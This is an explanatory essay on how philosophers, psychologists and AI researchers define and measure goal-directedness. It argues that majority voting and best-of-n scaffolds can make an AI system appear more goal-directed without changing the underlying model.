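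Nagel also gave a formal version. Suppose a system is in some state G, and one of its parts changes in a way that would by itself take the system out of G. The system is directed towards G if its other parts then change so that it stays in G or returns to it. The more such changes it can make up for, the more strongly it is directed.

A rival account, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), argued that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship works this way, but a clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition to reach.

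Some of their own examples fit this requirement poorly. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for anything it sees after starting to alter the movement, and an engineer can design a machine to hit a lamp even if the machine cannot detect light. Rosenblueth and his co-authors classed such cases as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need feedback. They may have meant that a signal from the goal must come at some time, as when the frog sees the fly before it strikes.

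### The ball in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is plastic, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and persistent, because it comes back if someone flicks it. Yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because the same is true of nearly everything that settles into a steady state, such as a pendulum coming to rest.

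One reply is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly, since it corrects its course only while inside the bowl. Nagel rejected this because he thought the concept of goal-directedness would no longer distinguish anything if almost every process counted.

He instead required the variables that control a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. His example was the Watt governor, a device on a steam engine with arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed, whatever the spread of the arms. But the laws of motion make the force that pushes the marble back depend on how far it has moved from the bottom.

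Bedau answered with modified pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, so two independent variables govern its swing. Another has a steel bob above a magnet, so gravity and magnetism pull it back independently. Neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Nagel later required that the system's structure, and not just the laws of nature, produce the balance between disturbance and correction. Bedau replied that a marble in a bowl meets this condition too, because a shattered bowl no longer returns the marble to the centre.

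Bedau thinks the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value to anyone. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with a marble-and-bowl organ, and people who use a marble in a bowl to test whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system because something benefits from its movement.

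The demand for negative feedback also excludes the marble, which has no sensor to detect its error. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts that any definition based on behaviour can succeed. Such a definition would have to exclude the marble, identify one goal among several candidates, and allow for goals that a system never reaches. He suggests that goal-directed processes may instead share some internal feature, most plausibly a state that represents the end point and helps to bring it about. Otherwise, people may be projecting goals onto processes that remind them of deliberate action.

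Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel himself left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Nagel noted that people before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were directed towards goals.

### Measuring plasticity and persistence

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put the search for a definition aside and measured the two properties in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Their score for persistence is

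P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share of moves that would do so if the system moved randomly from the same place. Random movement scores 0, and a system that gets closer with every move scores 1. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of a straight line fitted to route length against starting distance. A system that always heads straight for the goal scores 1, because each extra metre of starting distance adds one metre to its route.

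They applied both scores to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel where a chemical that attracts them became more concentrated towards one end. They also tested a person who used one finger to search a metal plate for a heat source hidden underneath.

| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the goal line |
| Person | 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances | 0.18 |

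The person's persistence score was above zero even when they were too far from the source to feel any heat. Lee and McShea attribute this to the edges of the plate, since someone who avoids the edges and explores new ground will approach a hidden target more often than chance predicts. A person can therefore score above zero without receiving any signal from the goal.

The bacteria's high plasticity is also surprising. Suppose a walker on a line takes steps of equal length and moves towards its goal with probability p. On average it gets 2p − 1 steps closer with each step, so from a distance d it needs d/(2p − 1) steps. Its persistence is 2p − 1, and so is its plasticity if we use average route lengths. By this rough model, bacteria with a persistence of 0.04 should also have a plasticity of about 0.04.

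The most likely reason for the gap is that Lee and McShea calculated plasticity only from the bacteria that reached the goal line during the recording, whereas the person's runs all continued until the finger reached the source. Leaving out the other bacteria removes the longest routes, and removes more of them among bacteria that started far away, which flattens the line and raises the score. Lee and McShea, however, saw no reason to expect this to bias the slope. They warn against comparing the two experiments and stress that no score can show whether a system has a goal.

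### Invariance

Suppose an observer suspects a customer-service system of trying to stop people from cancelling their subscriptions. She words a request to cancel in four ways and records how often the system offers a discount instead. A system with the goal of keeping customers would have no reason to respond differently to each wording, so she treats a steady rate as a sign of that goal.

| Wording | Discount offered in one sample | Discount offered after a vote over 101 samples |
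|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | practically 100% |
| 2 | 70% | practically 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 98% |
| 4 | 55% | 84% |

The wording strongly affects the model's single samples, which is evidence against the suspected goal, but voting hides most of this effect. If the observer collected ten voted outputs for each wording, she would expect about two exceptions among the forty, compared with twelve or thirteen among forty single samples. With 1,001 samples per vote, even the fourth wording would produce a discount 99.9% of the time, and the system would pass her test almost perfectly.

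A vote can also exaggerate the effect of wording. If a fifth version of the request lowered the single-sample rate to 45%, the scaffold would offer the discount only 16% of the time. The model's rates for the fourth and fifth wordings would differ by ten percentage points, but the scaffold's would differ by 68. Whether a voting system passes an invariance test therefore depends largely on whether the single-sample rate stays on the same side of 50% for every wording.

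Best-of-n selection can hide much larger differences. If the verifier always ranks a discount first, a wording that lowers the single-sample discount rate to 5% still produces a discount in 99.4% of final outputs when n is 100. Here the invariance comes from the verifier, which applies the same ranking whatever the customer writes.

### Equifinality

Repeating the same action does not produce equifinality. A robot that always drives ten metres north ends in a different place from each starting point. For the robot to end in the same place each time, its actions have to vary with its position, and they can vary in that way without anything aiming at that place.

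Majority voting can reach the same end state from different starting points if the most common action in each situation happens to lead there. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey. A spider scans the ground before it sets off and keeps going after the prey is out of sight, so it seems to have planned its route. Experiments showed that it follows a simple rule, choosing which way to move at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines.

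A majority vote can make a weak rule of this kind look like a firm one. Suppose a long street is widest at a market in the middle and narrows towards both ends. A robot moves along it one house at a time until it reaches the market. In 60% of samples, the model that steers the robot picks the direction in which the street widens. If the robot starts ten houses away and acts on single samples, it needs 50 steps on average. With a vote over 101 samples before each step, it needs between ten and eleven on average. Both of Lee and McShea's scores would rise from 0.2 to about 0.96.

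An observer who sees the robot head for the market from either end of the street might conclude that it wants to go there. But the model only tends to choose wide streets, and the shape of the street guides the robot as the slope of a bowl guides a marble.

The other way is to generate routes at random and keep one that ends in the right place. Suppose a token on a large grid takes 20 steps, each equally likely to go north, south, east or west. It has about a 2% chance of ending on the square three columns east and one row north of its start. If a scaffold draws 200 such walks and a verifier passes only those that end on that square, the chance that all 200 miss is about 0.98^200, or 2%, so the scaffold has a successful route to choose about 98% of the time.

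The same scaffold can bring the token to the same square from other starting points, though less reliably from further away.

| Position of the chosen square | One random walk ends there | At least one of 200 does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 columns east, 1 row north | 1.9% | 98% |
| 4 columns east | 1.4% | 95% |
| 6 columns east | 0.5% | 67% |
| 10 columns east | 0.02% | 4% |

The token's behaviour fits Russell's description better than the robot's does. The robot takes nearly the same route every time it starts from the same house, while the token reaches its square by a different route on almost every run. Lee and McShea's measure would also give a misleading result for the token. Every selected route is 20 steps long, however far away the token starts, so the slope is zero and the plasticity score is infinite. A straight line to the goal scores 1.

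Discarding the failures also makes the supposed goal look clearer. Tugby discusses an example by the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat's behaviour doesn't show whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird. An observer who saw all 200 random walks would have the same difficulty, because the walks end all over the grid. An observer who sees only the selected walk finds the token on the same square each time.

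Even then, more than one goal may fit. If the chosen square is the only red one on the grid, the verifier may be checking for its colour or its position. Tugby considers the proposal that a system's goal depends on what it would do in other circumstances, such as what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. Under this proposal, the token's goal would depend on where the scaffold would send it if someone painted a different square red.

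### Persistence

Suppose someone pushes the token aside halfway through its route. If the scaffold detects the new position, it can draw another 200 walks from there and carry out one that ends on the chosen square. The new walks are as random as the old ones, so the model has corrected nothing. But an observer sees the token leave its route and reach the same square by a new path, which looks like a course correction.

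This works only under certain conditions:

- The scaffold has to sample again after the push. If it simply finishes the old route, a token that someone has moved two squares west will end two squares west of its target.
- The target has to remain within reach of the model's samples. From ten columns away, the scaffold would need about 18,000 walks for a 98% chance of success, and from more than 20 columns away, no walk of 20 steps can succeed.
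- The verifier has to know where each route would end before the token moves. If it calculates this from an outdated position, it will select routes that miss.

A vote passes the test for a different reason. If someone carries the robot further down the street, it turns back towards the market because the wider direction still leads there. But if they carry it into a side street that widens towards the harbour, the vote will take it to the harbour just as steadily. MAKER would similarly fail at the Towers of Hanoi, because after most disturbances its procedure no longer leads to the finished stack.

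Some conditions that philosophers added to exclude the marble would not exclude these scaffolds. The model, the vote counter and the verifier are separate programs, and if someone disconnects them, any output from one is compatible with any output from another. They therefore seem to meet Nagel's independence condition, but meeting it shows only that someone assembled the system from parts. Bedau's condition would not exclude the scaffolds either if their output is useful to the people who run them.

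Tests for negative feedback and inner representation better distinguish best-of-n selection from majority voting. The token's verifier stores the chosen square, compares it with the end of each route, and uses any mismatch to decide which routes the scaffold may carry out. If the scaffold samples again after each push, the whole system has something like the feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues required. If it selects one route in advance and doesn't sample again, it is more like the striking frog. A plain vote doesn't store a target or measure an error, so if a voting system does either, that ability must come from the model or another part of the scaffold.

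### Where voting makes a system less coherent

A system that pursues a goal should also give answers that do not contradict one another. Voting does not ensure this, and it can make a system contradict itself more often than its individual samples do.

Suppose an insurer pays a claim if and only if the loss was accidental and the customer reported it on time. A model assesses one claim, and its samples split equally among three positions.

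| Share of samples | Accidental? | Reported on time? | Pay the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers break the insurer's rule even though every sample follows it. If the scaffold votes separately on each question over 101 samples, it returns these contradictory answers about 99.9% of the time. Legal scholars know the pattern from courts with several judges and call it the doctrinal paradox.

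A scaffold that asked each question once, in separate calls, would break the rule only 48% of the time, and one that took all three answers from a single sample would never break it. Voting on complete sets of answers would also keep them consistent, but here the three sets would tie.

Majority votes between pairs of options can form a cycle. Suppose that a third of a model's samples rank three hotels in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds of the samples then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With 101 samples per vote, the scaffold will almost always choose the hotel that two thirds of the samples prefer. If it had booked A and could pay a small fee to change its booking, it would swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. It would then have paid three fees to return to its original booking.

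No fixed ranking of the hotels would produce those choices. Best-of-n selection avoids the circle if the samples include both hotels and the verifier gives each hotel one number, because numbers have a fixed order. A judge model that compares hotels two at a time may not avoid it, because its comparisons may themselves be circular.

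## How voting raises a formal score of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may credit a system with goals whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The score measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises a given utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Voting makes behaviour easier to predict, so it can raise the score without changing the model.

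### How the score works

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, and the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time.

The observer begins with a causal model in which the cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and the position and move together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. She treats the move as the decision and chooses a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

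Next, she works out how a mouse with that utility function might behave. It could be good or bad at getting cheese, so she considers every average utility it could achieve and, for each, takes the most random policy that achieves it. A policy is the set of probabilities with which the mouse takes each action in each situation. Choosing the most random one means that she assumes nothing about the mouse except its level of success. An 80% success rate gives an average utility of 0.6. A mouse that always found the cheese on the left and found it 60% of the time on the right would have the same average, but the policy in her set is the more random one, with 80% on both sides. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

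q(action) = e^(β × expected utility of the action) / (sum of the same term over all actions)

The parameter β sets how reliably the mouse picks the better action. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at β = log 2 (about 0.69) it gets the cheese 80% of the time.

Finally, she finds the policy in the set that best predicts what the mouse actually does and compares it with random guessing:

MEG = average of [log q(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

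The best predictor of this mouse is the 80% policy, whose average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing between two actions gets log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and the score is zero if the decision cannot affect the outcome. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

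### Nine mice take a vote

MacDermott and colleagues' formula can also be applied to voting, which they did not consider. Suppose that nine of these mice choose a direction independently, and a scaffold moves a cart in the direction most of them chose. At least five of the nine choose the cheese 98% of the time. The best-fitting β rises from 0.69 to 1.96, and the score from 0.19 to about 0.60, although each mouse chooses just as it did before.

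MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. On that reading, twenty runs of a single mouse would typically favour the cheese hypothesis over chance by about 47 to 1, and twenty runs of the cart by about 150,000 to 1.

The nine mice's separate scores add up to 1.73, but their vote scores only 0.60. An observer who saw every mouse's choice would therefore have stronger evidence that the cheese attracts them than one who saw only the vote, and she would also see that each mouse goes the wrong way one time in five.

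Random moves lower the score. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues took an agent that moved optimally through a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge, and made it act at random part of the time. They used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted its behaviour. The score was 26.1 with 10% random moves, 2.9 with 50% and 0.1 with 70%. These scores can exceed 0.69 because the agent makes many decisions. Sampling such an agent several times before every move and taking the most common choice would remove most of the random moves and raise the score again.

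With the task's real reward as the utility function, an agent that made 10% of its moves at random scored only 2.4, while a fully optimal agent aiming for a single goal square scored 37.8. This is probably because MEG's policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas a random move is as likely to go towards the cliff as in any other direction. Removing the last few random moves might therefore raise the score most.

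### The choice of outcome decides the result

A mouse that goes left 80% of the time, wherever the cheese is, finds the cheese on half of its runs, so assuming that it wants cheese predicts its moves no better than chance. A vote of nine such mice goes left 98% of the time and still finds the cheese on half of the runs. But if the observer assumes that the goal is to be on the left, voting raises the score from 0.19 to 0.60, as it did for the cheese-seeking mice.

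Voting can also lower a score. Suppose a third mouse always goes left when the cheese is on the left, and goes right 40% of the time when the cheese is on the right. The cheese has some influence on where the mouse goes, but voting removes most of it because left is the more common choice in both situations.

| Mouse | Outcome scored | One mouse | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Getting the cheese | 0.19 | 0.60 |
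| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Being on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Goes left 80% of the time, wherever the cheese is | Getting the cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Goes left 80% of the time, wherever the cheese is | Being on the left | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Prefers left, but the cheese has some influence | Getting the cheese | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Prefers left, but the cheese has some influence | Being on the left | 0.19 | 0.30 |

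The observer's choice of outcome therefore decides whether the second mouse appears to have a goal, and even small changes to that choice matter. If the outcome includes where the cheese was as well as whether the mouse got it, the mouse's score rises from zero to 0.19. A utility function can then reward finding cheese on the left and missing cheese on the right, which amounts to rewarding the mouse for being on the left.

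MacDermott and colleagues warn about cases where the outcome being measured is barely distinct from the action, as "being on the left" is from going left. With a wide enough choice of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They conclude that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. This applies especially to voting, because voting makes most policies nearly deterministic. A scaffold that votes over enough samples would score close to the maximum on its own outputs, almost regardless of what they were. Conversely, a system that pursues an outcome nobody thought to measure may get a low score.

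In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a real model a task like the mouse's. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid, and it performed about equally well when they rotated or reflected the grid or swapped the start and the goal. They then gave it two equally short routes, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, perhaps because it associated keys with progress in games. If we treat this as a single choice with the same odds on every run, the MEG score for picking up the key is 0.06. With a majority vote over nine samples, the system would pick up the key 86% of the time and score 0.30, so it would look much more like a system that collects keys.

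### Scores hold only for the situations measured

The mouse that prefers left scores zero for cheese only because the cheese is on the left and right equally often. If the cheese were on the left in 90% of runs, the mouse would score 0.12 for cheese and a vote of nine would score 0.33. If it were always on the left, the scores would be 0.19 and 0.60, the same as for mice that follow the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores, because a different first move may lead them to spend the rest of the time in different parts of the environment. As a remedy, they suggest scoring behaviour after changes to the environment, an idea taken from Kenton and colleagues' earlier causal definition of an agent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on how well an agent's past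 behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment, even if we assume that a model of the world guides its behaviour.

Calculating MEG also requires the observer to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of the system's outputs is not enough. An outsider studying a commercial product usually cannot run these policies.

### Comparing a goal with a simple rule

MEG compares the goal hypothesis only with chance, so any regular behaviour that fits the chosen outcome counts as evidence of a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used a stronger alternative than chance. They calculated the probability that a system is an "agent", which pursues one of a set of goals, rather than a "device", which follows a rule that determines its next move from its last move and what is in front of it.

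In tests of this calculation, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. When it went straight to one balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the calculation overwhelmingly favoured a device, although its movement was perfectly regular.

If the triangle circled with occasional random moves, a vote before each move would make it circle more regularly and so look more like a device. For the mouse that prefers left, the rule "go left" is as simple as the goal "be on the left", so a steadier output would hardly help to tell the two apart. The method also depends on the observer's choices. Orseau and colleagues allowed only the four balloons as goals, and they describe their result as a subjective probability.

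### Whether such a score can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept that such scores can still be useful if people state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings.

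Some of their objections rest on unusual cases in which every way of moving is equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. This happens if the maze contains no cheese, or if the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in both cases, provided that the utility function assigns the same value to all the possible endings, because every policy then has the same average utility and the observer's set contains only the random policy. Rajcic and Søgaard note that zero is also the highest possible score in the maze without cheese, which makes all behaviour there equally goal-directed. This is not a problem if MEG measures evidence, because a mouse's behaviour in a maze without cheese is not evidence of whether it wants cheese.

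Their objection about how precisely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger. All three goals predict the same moves, so no score based on those moves can distinguish them. An experimenter can separate some of them by changing the situation, such as by offering a different piece of cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. But she will always leave some finer distinctions untested, so a high score supports a group of goals rather than a single one.

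The score depends on prior choices, but it is not merely a matter of opinion. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency depends on such choices, including where to draw the system's boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal. For example, someone could interpret a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having exactly that goal. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet people who agree on the frame measure the same speed. Similarly, everyone who scores the mouse that prefers left on getting the cheese, with the cheese equally often on each side, will get zero. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar reply, that a formal measure makes its interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives.

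Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but the intended use of the score can settle it. The score is 0.19 with the boundary around one cheese-seeking mouse and 0.60 with the boundary around all nine mice and the vote counter. Someone who wants to predict the cart needs the higher score, while someone who plans to use one of the mice elsewhere needs the lower one. It would be a mistake to attribute the cart's score to a single mouse.

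Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculations become unmanageable when agents respond to one another, as when two mice compete for the same cheese. This does not affect a plain vote, in which no sample sees the others, but it could affect teams of agents that communicate. One way around the problem is to model the group as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) tested this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where the citizens of each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function.

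Compared with assuming pollution would stay the same, this reduced the error by 89% when each country used the median vote, but increased it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. A random citizen is comparable to a single sample, so here too, voting made the same members look more like a unified agent. But these citizens were designed to have preferences, whereas a model's samples may not have any.

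### Looking for goals inside a model

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical of looking for goals inside a model. They criticise *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which they say trains classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. In their experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, so Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks do not encode goals directly.

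That conclusion is too strong, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. A classifier that sees only raw weights may therefore fail even if a network's activity would reveal its task. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found such information in the activity of Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it wrote programs with several parts. They read the output of 122 of its attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. In over 90% of cases, this output revealed what the next part would do three tokens before the model began writing it. When they copied the output into the model as it wrote a program in another language, it usually wrote different code that performed the same operation.

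The prompt had already listed every part of the task, so the researchers found a plan for the next step of a given assignment. The model also kept most of its ability when they blocked those 122 heads from reading the task, and its ability fell sharply only when they blocked 250. The experiment shows that researchers can find some goal-like states inside a model, but not that every goal has a readable form.

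### How fully a model uses its abilities

MEG does not separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may try hard to find the cheese and still score close to zero. Arghal and colleagues found signs of this problem in GPT-OSS-20B. They used the model's internal activity to reconstruct its picture of the grid, and on average 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one.

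Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-ability performance − random performance)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does not solve the task perfectly, and 0 if it performs no better than chance.

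In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked each model to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a model had to measure several times to get a good estimate. They also asked each model to estimate the height of one block, and used the errors in those estimates to simulate how tall a tower the model could have built. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, and carrying out such a plan despite random disturbances.

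The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all released by early 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still did not use its abilities fully.

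Everitt and colleagues' formula shows how voting could change the score, although they did not test models inside scaffolds. Suppose that after each measurement of a block, 40% of a model's samples choose to measure it again. Acting on single samples, the model would take 1.7 measurements per block on average. With a majority vote over 101 samples each time, it would nearly always stop after one, and the system would appear to make less effort. If 60% of samples chose to measure again, voting would raise the average from 2.5 measurements to about 50, and the system would look far more thorough.

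Voting on final answers has a similar effect. Suppose a task gives credit only for the best of four arrangements, so random choice succeeds 25% of the time. Suppose also that the model's abilities are such that it could succeed 80% of the time, and that all its wrong samples give the same arrangement.

| Samples with the best arrangement | GD, one sample | GD, vote over 9 | GD, vote over 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
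| 60% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 0.27 | 0.03 | −0.42 |

According to Everitt and colleagues, a score above 1 means that the experimenter has misjudged the model's abilities. Here she measured those abilities with single samples but scored a system that votes. She could correct this by measuring the abilities with the same vote. If that raised the 80% to 98% with nine samples and practically 100% with 101, the voting scores in the top row would become 0.66 and 0.97. The larger vote would still bring the system's score close to 1, even though 40% of the model's samples fell short of the best arrangement.

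## Experiments that tell a stable bias from pursuit of an outcome

Voting can change how goal-directed a system looks, so the simplest experiment is to turn off the voting and examine the model's single samples.

### Switching off the vote

Suppose a travel assistant whose scaffold takes a majority vote over 101 samples recommends the train over the plane 98% of the time, and someone suspects that it aims to cut emissions. An experimenter gives the model the same request at the same temperature, draws 400 single samples, and finds that 60% recommend the train. By the binomial formula given earlier, a vote should then return the train 65% of the time with three samples, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. If the scaffold's output matches these rates at each number of samples, voting alone explains why it is more consistent than single samples. When there are more than two possible answers, she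 can estimate the expected rates without the formula by taking votes over random groups of her stored samples.

An experimenter should vary the number of samples, because its effect depends on the selection method. If 20% of single samples recommend the train, a majority vote recommends it 10% of the time with three samples and 1% with eleven. Best-of-n selection with a verifier that prefers trains recommends it 49% of the time with three samples and 91% with eleven. If the samples are correlated, the vote will stay closer to the single-sample rate than these figures, which assume independent samples.

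She also needs a separate prediction for each condition. If the model recommends the train in 90% of samples for short trips and 30% for long ones, the average is 60%, but the scaffold will recommend it for nearly every short trip and almost no long ones. The predictions are also less precise than the measurements they are based on. With 400 samples, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with true rates from about 55% to 65%, which would produce rates from 63% to 85% in a majority vote over eleven samples.

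A match does not explain why the model recommends the train in 60% of samples. A model that tries to minimise emissions but miscalculates 40% of the time would match just as well as one that merely favours the word "train". Zhang and colleagues' simulation of fixed preferences has the same limit. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenter has to change the actions' outcomes.

### Devaluing the outcome

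Psychologists face the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes their standard solution, outcome devaluation, which has three stages:

- The rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
- Without the lever, the experimenter gives the rat pellets and an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to dislike the pellets. A control group receives the same pellets and injections on separate days.
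- Both groups get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

Withholding the pellets in the last stage matters because a rat that received them could learn to stop pressing from the unpleasant result alone. Without them, it has to combine its knowledge that pressing produces pellets with the fact that it no longer wants them. A rat that does this presses less than the controls, while a rat acting out of habit presses as before, even though it would refuse a pellet.

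A goal-directed action can become habitual. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with the classic discovery that devaluing the outcome reduces lever pressing after moderate training but not after extended training.

More practice does not always produce a habit, however. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press only while a tone was playing. After more than 1,000 rewarded presses, devaluation still reduced their pressing, although other training methods can produce a habit after about 360. In a later comparison, rats that earned a reward during every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned one during only half of the tones did not, though both groups earned the same number of rewards. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to an action when its reward is fully predictable. He also reports that an unexpected reward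 or a change of surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again. A devaluation test therefore shows what controls an action under the conditions of the test, and the result may not hold under other conditions.

Experimenters can also devalue food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. They could drink that flavour for 45 minutes before one test, and a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other. Because they drank similar amounts both times, fullness alone cannot explain the difference.

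A majority vote could hide such a result, just as it hid the effect of wording in the discount example. If devaluation lowered the rate of an action from 90% to 60% of a model's samples, a system that took the majority vote of 101 samples would still almost always choose that action, and so would seem to act from habit.

### Changing which action leads where

Devaluation changes how much an outcome is worth but not how to reach it. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains how an agent can pass a devaluation test without planning, by storing a forecast of the situations each choice usually leads to and combining it with up-to-date values. This works when the values change, but the forecast goes out of date when the routes change.

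An experiment with human participants tested both kinds of change. One starting point led to $10 and the other to $1. For some participants, the experimenters swapped the amounts at the two ends. For others, they swapped the paths instead, so that each starting point led to the opposite end. Both changes made the second starting point the better choice, but an agent relying on a stored forecast would adapt only to the change in amounts.

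*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) turns tasks of this kind into text prompts. In one, room 1 leads through room 3 to $10 in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to $50 in room 6. The prompt then either raises the reward in room 5 to $100 or swaps the routes, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Either change makes room 1 the right choice instead of room 2, so a model that keeps answering "room 2" fails both versions.

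The eight models that Momennejad and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, are now several generations old. They managed some of the simpler tasks but often invented paths that did not exist or went round in loops. These failures provide little evidence about goals, since a model may try to find the most money but lose track of the rooms. The researchers also cite earlier work in which MuZero, a program that plans ahead with a learned model of its environment, failed to adapt when rewards changed, so a system can fail the test even though it plans. Success shows that a model can pursue an outcome when prompted to, but not that it pursues any outcome of its own.

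### Moving the object

Another design separates an object from its location. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (Hernik and Southgate, 2012) describes Woodward's 1998 experiment, in which infants repeatedly saw someone reach for one of two objects. The experimenter then swapped the objects, so the next reach could go to the same place or the same object, but not both. Infants looked longer at a reach to the same place. Researchers take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants had apparently expected the person to reach for the same object.

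Infants did not show this expectation if they had first seen only one object. Some researchers thought the infants recognised a goal but could not tell whether the agent would prefer the new object. Hernik and Southgate suspected instead that repeatedly approaching the only object available is weak evidence of a goal. They showed 32 infants an animated red block approaching a single object. For half, the block went around a wall, and for the rest, it took the same curved path with no wall in the way.

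The object then moved to the other side and a new one took its place. In the group that had seen the wall, 12 of 16 infants looked longer when the block approached the new object, compared with 7 of 16 in the other group. Neither group knew which object the block would prefer, so the lack of that information cannot explain the difference. The infants seem to have needed another sign of a goal, such as an efficient detour.

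The block was a cartoon and had no goal. These studies show that observers see a goal when an action is repeated and takes a sensible-looking route, and scaffold output can easily have both features. But the swap is still a good test of the agent itself, because it shows whether the agent follows the object or the place.

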